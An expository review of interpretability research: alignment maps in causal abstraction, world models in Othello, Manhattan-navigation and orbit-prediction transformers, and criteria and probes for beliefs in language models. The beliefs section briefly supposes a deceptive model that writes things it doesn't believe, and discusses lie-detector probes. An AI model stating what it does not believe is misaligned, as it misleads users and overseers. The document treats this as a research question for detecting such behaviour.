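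Suppose input 17 has B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, and input 42 has B1 = 0 and B2 = 0. With one coordinate for B1, one for B2 and one left over, input 17 becomes (17, 17, 17). Swapping in B1 from input 42 gives (42, 17, 17). No input produces this mixture, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. B1 and B2 are now both 0, so the algorithm outputs "yes". The designer chooses activations that make the network output "yes" too, which exist by the third assumption. There are infinitely many of them, enough to give every mixture its own. Doing this for all mixtures gives an accuracy of 100 percent.

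Here the network only keeps the inputs distinct and turns activations into answers. The comparison of B1 with B2 is built into the alignment map. A powerful alignment map can itself perform the algorithm's computation, much as a powerful probe can.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of different complexity, from rotations to invertible neural networks with several layers. On the equality task, they used a network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work, which could suggest that the layer no longer kept the variables in usable form. The drop disappeared when they used the non-linear map. The most complex map also scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights.

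The researchers failed to match one algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the answer from the copy. It scored around 50 percent with every type of map. When they trained the non-linear map on 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99 percent of those swaps right, but when they trained it on 1,280,000, it got no more than 55 percent right, even on the swaps it was trained on. The map could memorise a short list of answers but was too small for the function that the theorem describes.

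The results for language models were more extreme. In the Mary and John task, the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learn the task, but the non-linear map reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to get the task right at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map had matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that do the task correctly.

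### Many explanations of one small network

Simple maps can cause trouble too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and their maps only assigned ranges of activations in groups of units to the values 0 and 1.

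Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for checking whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second checks for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first". Their inner variables differ, since when both inputs are 1, "at least one" is 1 but both of the second algorithm's variables are 0. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. Starting from the network instead of an algorithm, the researchers found 85 parts that could each do the task alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

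In larger networks, with up to five units per hidden layer, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of all the networks had exactly one perfect match. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the matches to one.

Two binary inputs give only four basic cases, so it is perhaps unsurprising that many explanations fit. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, which suggests that more complex behaviour narrows the choice. But the problem remained in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do those layers' job. Nobody has made a comparable count for a large language model, because there are far too many candidates.

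### Putnam's rock

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that on a naive view of computation, almost any object runs almost any program. Suppose a program passes through the states P, Q and P. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of states. If we label the first and third "P" and the second "Q", then on this view the rock has run the program. These are called triviality arguments, because they make the claim that an object runs a program trivially true.

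Chalmers replied that the labels don't describe what the rock would have done in other circumstances. To run a program, a system must have parts that correspond to the program's parts and that would affect one another in the same way if their states were different. The rock fails this test, but an alignment map like the one in the theorem passes it, because it gives the right answer for every swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

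They are still inclined to accept that a network matched in this way implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. Someone with the map can use it to control the network as the algorithm prescribes, which the labels on a rock don't allow. But they add that such a claim, even if true, may explain very little. The random language models support this. A researcher with the right map can make one produce the correct name after a swap, but the model can't do the task without the map. The match therefore can't explain how a model does the task.

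### Which maps should count?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The second circuit then clearly has no B2, because no weighted sum of D1 and D2 shows whether they are equal. This restriction also fits the language model results better. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance.

The restriction assumes that networks store variables along directions or in flat subspaces. There is some reason to expect this, because each layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input, so later layers can easily use information in this form. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can be exceptions, with a vector's direction encoding a symbol and its length encoding the symbol's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained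 language model, although some variables need several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The lack of examples may be partly because most researchers have looked with linear tools.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The dispute about patching subspaces was about linear directions as well.

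Another option is to allow any map but penalise complexity. This assumes that networks store their variables in forms that are simple by the researcher's measure. Nobody has a principled way to trade complexity against accuracy either, so it is unclear whether 90 percent accuracy with a rotation is better evidence than 100 percent with an eight-layer map. Researchers never settled the same question for probes. Changes in the required complexity during training may be more informative than its level at any one point. As the largest Pythia model trained, maps with only one or two layers eventually fitted it perfectly, so training had made the variable easier to reach.

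Researchers can also test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' main experiments tested it on new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When they used different names, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 percent and the linear one did reasonably well. This is the most convincing of the remedies, because a map that works like a list of answers has no entries for names that weren't in its training data. This test assumes that a network handles new cases with the same parts as old ones. A network that had learned a separate rule for each name might fail even if it kept track of who gave what to whom.

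A map that generalises can also be useful. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison where the price is in Turkish lira.

The fourth remedy is to run the same search on random networks, as with the null models for probes. This assumes that an untrained network lacks the variable, which is reasonable if the network has to compute the variable but not if it is already obvious in the input. The result also depends on the map. With the non-linear map and familiar names, the random and trained models both score 100 percent, so we can't learn anything about training by comparing them. With new names, their scores differ.

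### Tests from 2026

One response is to test only whether two networks use the same algorithm, which is easier than identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) do this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter to the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if there is no difference and 0 if the network's own variants are always closer.

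They tried this on transformers built by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01. On the Mary and John task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which agrees with earlier studies of how they do the task. However, the method can't be used to identify which algorithm a network uses. It also still assumes linearity, because it measures similarity by how well a linear function turns one network's activations into the other's.

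Another response is to improve the score. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten systems whose correct explanations are known, including a gas, a logic circuit and a transformer compiled from a written program. They also set up six controlled experiments, each with an explanation whose fault was hard to detect. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six faults. It checks only the final output, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables, and it does not disturb the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six faults. It also disturbs the parts treated as irrelevant and counts any effect against the explanation.

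Thirty random interventions were enough to expose most of the faulty explanations, but the number needed grows as the error becomes rarer. If an explanation is wrong for one intervention in 1,000, a 95 percent chance of finding an error requires about 3,000 random interventions. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure doesn't rule out maps made complicated enough to pass.

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out another problem with demanding a perfect match. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm modified to include this exception fits the network perfectly, but by that algorithm's standard the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, one has to prefer the original algorithm, which is simpler but fits less well. There can be good reasons to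 prefer it, for instance if it is a better guide to new cases, or if further training tends to remove the exception.

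## Does a network that makes mistakes lack a world model?

A network may make mistakes because its map of the world is bad, or because it uses a good map badly, like Yetman's traveller in Toronto. Whether the mistakes count against a world model also depends on what "world model" means, and researchers have used the term loosely. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition based on what is inside a network rather than how well it performs.

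Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and a camera turns it into input for the network that drives the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan. Write *w* for a state of the world, *α* for the camera, *f*₁ for the network's layers up to the one under study, *g* for the function that reads the activations, and *φ* for the step from the real room to the floor plan. The condition is that, at least approximately,

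$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

for every *w*. Both *g* and *φ* must be simple. Otherwise *g* could do all the work itself, as a complicated alignment map can.

The definition requires only that the network represent the current state, not that it simulate the effects of actions. Perfect performance isn't enough to meet it, since a table of stored answers could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly without meeting the definition.

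Some networks meet the condition for uninteresting reasons, so the researchers add further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of the world, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't show that the model learned it. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could read it from the output. This rules out cases like a network trained to report the sentiment of reviews, which is bound to contain sentiment somewhere. A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *local* if it meets these conditions only for some inputs. The researchers suspect that a local world model is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

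### The Othello network

The best-known example is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network was given only the list of squares played in each game, not the state of the board, but its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time.

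Two-layer probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the activations with as little as 1.7 percent error, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. In 1,000 cases, they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and it worked about as well on boards that no legal game can reach.

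Linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20 percent, so the board seemed to be stored non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if neither is true, and a linear probe can't compute that from the two facts. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right for up to 99.6 percent of squares, and adding a direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier edits.

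Even so, the network doesn't always rely on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Perhaps it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. Editing the board still changed its predictions in end games, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts. When a network meets their definition only approximately, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take that as evidence of a world model that explains part of its behaviour, and brittle heuristics may explain the rest.

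### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) came to a more negative conclusion about networks trained to navigate Manhattan. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", and the network learns to predict the next move. They trained some networks on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered, and some on random walks.

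All of them chose a legal move nearly 100 percent of the time. Vafa and colleagues show that this can be weak evidence of a world model. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

They therefore looked further ahead, testing whether the networks allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. A perfect map scores 1 on this test, which they call sequence compression. The random-walk network scored 0.50, and the others scored 0.10 or less. They also drew the map implied by each network's routes, adding a street wherever a route required one. The random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over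 other streets. When they forced this network to take its least likely legal move three-quarters of the time, it completed only about half its rides. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

The researchers anticipated the objection that the network might have a good map but make mistakes in following it. To check, they took routes from the true map and randomly changed moves at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the network's routes. This rules out mistakes that are independent of one another, but the network could still have the right map and misjudge its position on it, because those errors would depend on where its position estimate had gone wrong.

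### What the network contains

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk network, which has 48 layers. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. To read the network's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections.

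To find out whether the network uses this information, they "teleported" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at X, one move west of its destination, and another intersection, T, is one move south of it. The right move is east from X and north from T. The researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T:

$$h_{\text{edited}} = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the network now chooses north, it is moving as if from T. The edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0 percent of the 4,202 intersections the researchers could test. In a separate set of 200 scenes, which they had also used to choose the strength of the edit, it worked 93 percent of the time. The success rate in those scenes was 8 percent when they used the directions of random intersections and zero when they made no edit.

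A map also has to show which intersections the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues tested for this in two ways. In the first, they added an intersection's direction to an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6 percent of streets, the direction that grew most, out of more than 4,500, was that of the correct next intersection. In the second, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight possible moves to predict where that move would lead. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections left out of their training, including for moves the taxi didn't make. The first test is better evidence that the network itself computes where a street goes, even though the probes scored higher.

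Knowing the streets isn't enough to reach a destination, and the network has a separate mechanism for that, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination, averaged the activations in each group, and combined the averages into two directions, one for the cosine of the bearing and one for the sine. The bearing is then

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(h \cdot v_{\sin},\; h \cdot v_{\cos})$$

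so equal positive values along the two directions mean a bearing of 45 degrees. On new rides, the median error was 18.1 degrees. When the researchers set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi went that way, with a median deviation that was also 18.1 degrees over up to 12 moves.

With the compass deleted, the network reached 23 percent of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94 percent, but more than 99 percent of its moves were still legal. Deleting two random directions instead made no difference. So the compass is separable from the network's ability to follow streets.

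### Where the illegal moves come from

A network with such a good map should not make errors that imply impossible streets. Beckmann and colleagues attribute these errors to superposition, the use of overlapping directions to represent different things. The directions for the intersections lie mostly within 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions, and each is on average only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour.

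Suppose the directions for two intersections have a cosine of 0.65, and the network records its true position with a strength of 500. The reading for the wrong intersection is then 0.65 × 500 = 325, and noise would have to add 175 to make it the larger of the two. If the strength drops to 240, the wrong reading is 156, and noise of 84 is enough. (These strengths are typical of those the researchers measured.)

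Most of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, an arrangement Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. A network that confuses two such intersections will usually still make a legal move, and it can then recover because it computes its position partly from its record of earlier positions.

The position signal weakens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such states make up only 0.1 percent of those in ordinary rides. Rides like those behind the reconstructed map had origins and destinations a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. In those rides, the share was 5.4 percent, and these states accounted for 57 percent of the rides that left the map.

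Overlap between directions is only part of the explanation. In about half of the illegal moves, either a wrong intersection with an overlapping direction had the strongest reading, or the right intersection did but wrong ones still influenced the move. In another 29 percent, the strongest wrong direction hardly overlapped with the right one, and Beckmann and colleagues describe the corruption as too severe to count as superposition. A further 16 percent occurred when a signal to give up and stop was active. All these cases share a noisy record of position. Removing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of failure.

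If the map is good and the position estimate is bad, supplying the right position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection after every move:

| Test | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Sequence compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

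The first result is the largest but the least surprising, because an intersection's direction itself raises the probability of the moves that are legal there. The detour test is harder, and most of the failures remained. Some of these had little to do with the map, such as the network stopping in the wrong place, which happened in about a tenth of detour rides. The repair shows that a faulty position estimate causes many of the errors, but not that it causes all of them.

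Results from Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the compression test is a poor test of whether a network has a map. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The map and the position had not changed, so the score mainly measures how hard the rest of the ride is.

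### The same tests on other networks

Tests that found a map in every network would not be worth much. Beckmann and colleagues also applied theirs to the two networks trained on shortest routes:

| | Random walks | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, altered lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 99.6% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Intersections where teleporting usually works | 94.0% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
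| Next intersections read correctly by probes | 89.2% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 18.1° | 25.8° | 23.2° |
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 71.7% | 74.7% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The same measures thus give different results for different networks. The random-walk network has a map but doesn't always locate itself on it, while the other two have a working compass but largely lack a usable map. This fits their behaviour, since a network with a compass and a poor map can do well on familiar routes and fail as soon as something forces it off them. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. The network in the last column is as large as the random-walk network and processed more text in total, so the variety of the routes probably mattered more.

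The verdict of "largely absent" depends partly on the method used. In their original study, Vafa and colleagues had trained a linear probe that read the current intersection correctly 91 percent of the time in the shortest-route network. Beckmann and colleagues' trained probe was similarly accurate, at 92.3 percent, compared with 53.9 percent for their averaged directions. But the probe's directions were worse for teleporting the taxi, succeeding in 20.5 percent of scenes, compared with 35.5 percent for the averaged directions. The network clearly contains information about position, but the tests did not find a form of it that works for most intersections when someone edits it.

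Nor does a better driver always have a better map. Two smaller networks, also trained on random walks, made fewer illegal moves and handled detours better than the large one, although their maps scored about the same. The record of position in these networks was wrong less often. (They had also trained for six times as long on the same data.)

### How much this settles

The random-walk network largely meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions. Its map seems to be learned, since a linear function could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude almost perfectly from its direction, but only about half as well in an untrained network. The map is plausibly emergent, because the more than 4,500 intersections share only 104 different sets of legal moves, so those moves alone aren't enough to work out where the taxi is. The teleportation test shows that the map is causal. It is also somewhat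 local, since it guides the taxi less reliably on rides to distant places.

The network still fails by Vafa and colleagues' definition, under which a network recovers the world only if it can produce exactly the sequences that the world allows. This one produces some that Manhattan doesn't allow, and someone who wants directions can reasonably care more about those errors than about the activations in layer 18. But Vafa and colleagues' claim that the network's internal picture of the city is incoherent doesn't follow from its output, and the evidence from its activations is against that claim.

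Some of the internal evidence is open to question too. In one of the smaller networks, the score on the first street test, counting any result in the top five, fell from 59 to 32 percent over most of the training, while the probes' score rose from 72 to 83 percent. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that success on the first test is good evidence that a network encodes streets, but failure isn't evidence that it doesn't. That is reasonable, since the averaged prompt leaves out the earlier positions that the network normally uses. But it means the evidence for streets in the smaller networks comes mostly from probes. The researchers also haven't shown that the network uses the latitude and longitude that one can read from it, so its map may be more like a list of connections than a drawing of the city.

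The biggest limitation is the setting. Manhattan has a few thousand intersections, each move from an intersection always leads to the same place, and the researchers had the true map, so they could define every state in advance and average over many visits to each one. Nobody can list all the states of an office or a conversation, and the same action there can have different results. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what further abilities a network would need in such settings.

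### Planets without gravity

A network can also make almost no mistakes and still lack the world model that people expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity,

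$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. They chose not to look inside the network, because the mechanisms of large models are hard to understand and may not show how a model will behave on new data. They trained it a little further on a new task instead. If it already works with masses and distances, it should easily learn anything that depends on them in a simple way.

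After training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). It found Newton's law every time when it used the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses and distances. Vafa and colleagues say the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The network may have had no law at all, since a program that searches for formulas will always return one.

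A network can fail this kind of test and still contain the variable. Vafa and colleagues ran a version of the test on a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games. After further training on arbitrary yes-or-no labels for boards, the transformer was no better at giving identical boards the same label than a network that had never seen Othello (0.70 compared with 0.71). Yet other researchers had used probes to read the board from inside a network trained on the same kind of games, and had changed its moves by editing that internal board. A network can evidently use a variable for its original task without relying on it to learn a new one. Vafa and colleagues found signs that their Othello networks relied on the set of legal moves instead. When they trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves. They treat this reliance on legal moves as a shortcut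 used in place of a world model, but the taxi network groups intersections by their legal moves and also has a map.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the original network didn't learn the law of gravity because it couldn't tell distances accurately, and the force depends on them. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which tokens were close together in space, and it had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the token vectors had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blur.

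Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. These networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they were given. With 100, linear probes could recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks given 100 positions resemble Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and those given two resemble Newton, who explained orbits by a force. The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes that the same data can have more than one world model, and that the transformer had learned Kepler's.

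That conclusion applies to the new networks. For the original one, Liu and colleagues show only that its coordinates were blurred. They also relied on linear probes alone, so they haven't shown that the networks use either the ellipse or the force. The result for force is less impressive than it looks, too. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass, is approximately

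$$a \approx \frac{r_{\text{next}} - 2\,r_{\text{now}} + r_{\text{before}}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

In suitable units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has an acceleration towards the sun of exactly 1. With Liu and colleagues' time step of 0.2, the formula gives 0.997. So anyone who has the two input positions and a correct prediction of the next one can get the force by adding and subtracting. A network that predicts well from two positions will almost inevitably contain the force, which is close to the kind of triviality that the "emergent" condition is meant to exclude. The ellipse is more informative, because it can't be worked out from the next position alone.

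When every orbit in the training data is an ellipse, training does little to favor Newton's model over Kepler's. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic motion, where the same laws of force still apply but the paths are no longer ellipses.

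## Do language models have beliefs?

Researchers could check the taxi network's record of its position against a real street map, but they have no equivalent reference for a language model's beliefs. A list of true sentences isn't enough, because a belief can be false. The model's own statements aren't enough either, because it may write things it doesn't believe.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a language model could have beliefs even though it is trained only to predict the next word. They say that critics who rule this out confuse what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Natural selection rewarded humans for leaving descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do so. Keeping track of which sentences are true may likewise help a model predict text, but only experiments can show whether any model does this.

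Economists and psychologists often measure people's beliefs with bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. But nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether one would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

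### Four criteria

They propose four criteria for counting such a representation as a belief, all of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning that the beliefs a probe reads should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. A probe that had learned to read sentence length would fail, because it would be right only about half the time. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth correlates with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

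Coherence means that a probe's readings are consistent with one another. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same probability as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A probe that gives 0.7 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Paris is in France and Proust was French" is incoherent, because the second sentence can be true only if the first is. Nobody expects perfect coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

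Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work on every subject. A probe that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities does not meet this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the criterion is partly about what is useful to researchers. A model could keep track of the truth with a different variable for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief.

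The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose somebody asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If a probe detects the change but the recommendation stays the same, the probe fails this test. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's other goals. For example, true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things.

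### The probes that failed on "not"

Researchers had already built probes for truth that relied on one criterion at a time. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without telling it which sentences were true. They turned each question into two opposite statements and trained the probe to give them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ that minimise

$$\big(p_1 - (1 - p_2)\big)^2 + \min(p_1, p_2)^2$$

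The first term of the loss rewards coherence, meaning that the probabilities the probe gives a statement and its opposite add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would be perfectly coherent, so the second term penalises hedging by adding the square of the smaller probability. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A method like this might reveal what a model believes about questions to which nobody knows the answer. But other properties, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement, also usually switch between a statement and its opposite, so the method might find one of those instead of truth.

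Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell relied on accuracy instead. In 2023 they trained probes on statements labelled true or false, and the probes did well on new statements of the same kind. Their data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". In their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Burns's method also failed on negations.

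This could mean that the probes were bad or that the models had no variable for truth. The failure alone doesn't show which. Suppose a model contains two numbers. One, *t*, is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The other, *m*, is 1 if the words belong together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do, and −1 if they don't. In sentences without "not", *t* and *m* are always equal, so a probe that reads either of them, or their sum, will get every sentence right. In negated sentences they are opposite. "Paris is not the capital of France", for example, has *t* = −1 and *m* = 1. A probe that reads *m* gets every negated sentence wrong, and one that reads the sum gets 0 and can only guess. These probes fail even though the model contains *t*, and a probe would fail in the same way on a model that contained only *m*.

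Later results suggest that the early probes were at least partly to blame. A comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a post about newer probes, describes two sets of negated statements in which the true ones tend to be less probable as text than the false ones (the correlations between truth and probability were −0.63 and −0.89). Truth probes still often worked on these sets, so they can't simply have been detecting how probable the text was. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined truth-related signals in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. A classifier that compared activations with the averages for true and false statements, using only two to eight dimensions, did as well as a trained probe. In GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave 90 percent of the performance possible with all the data.

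A truth signal that spans several dimensions may be several variables rather than one. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, and they treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. The early probes probably measured something real, but inaccurately.

### Testing all four together

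In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to language models, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' output. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays the right role.

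The result for uniformity needs care, because training a probe on several subjects can make separate variables look like one. Suppose that true and false sentences about cities have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those about plants have (0, 1) and (0, −1). These are two variables at right angles, but a probe that adds the two activations classifies all four cases correctly, and steering along (1, 1) pushes sentences on both subjects towards "true". Testing the probe on a third subject, left out of the training, would reveal the problem if truth for that subject lay along yet another direction. The result for use also needs a comparison with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere in the model, since Wang and Veitch found that a strong enough edit to randomly chosen attention heads could make a model more truthful.

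One way to tell belief from truth is to look at cases where the model is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studies when models retract answers they have just given. Its probes indicated that models tended to treat the answers they retracted as incorrect and the ones they stood by as correct, even when this didn't match the facts. Such mismatches would lower a probe's accuracy, but they are some of the best evidence that the probe detects the model's own view. Steering a model towards "incorrect" strongly encouraged retraction, and steering it towards "correct" suppressed it. Steering towards "incorrect" seemed to work both by making the model more likely to add information that could help check the answer, such as somebody's birthplace, and by increasing its attention to the answer it had given.

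Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied conflicting beliefs. For instance, they told a model that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, then asked it for the capital and let it reason before answering. To measure the strength of each candidate answer, they took each state (the activations at one layer and one step of the reasoning) and substituted it for the "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, that state counted for Paris. The "dominance" of Paris is the share of states that count for it. With 80 layers and 100 steps there are 8,000 states, so if 1,200 counted for Paris, its dominance would be 0.15.

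Changing the source of the false claim, or telling the model whom to trust, changed how dominant the two answers were. The difference in dominance predicted the final answer, and strengthening one answer steered the model to it in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases. After seeing examples, models could often predict the dominance of their own beliefs better than chance.

This is good evidence that something inside the model guides its answers. It is less clear that this something is a belief, since the measure detects the concept "Paris" and not the proposition that Paris is the capital. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over the whole computation so that a passing mention or a denial has little effect on the result. But when a model writes a long argument against New York, the words "New York" appear many times and presumably raise that concept's dominance.

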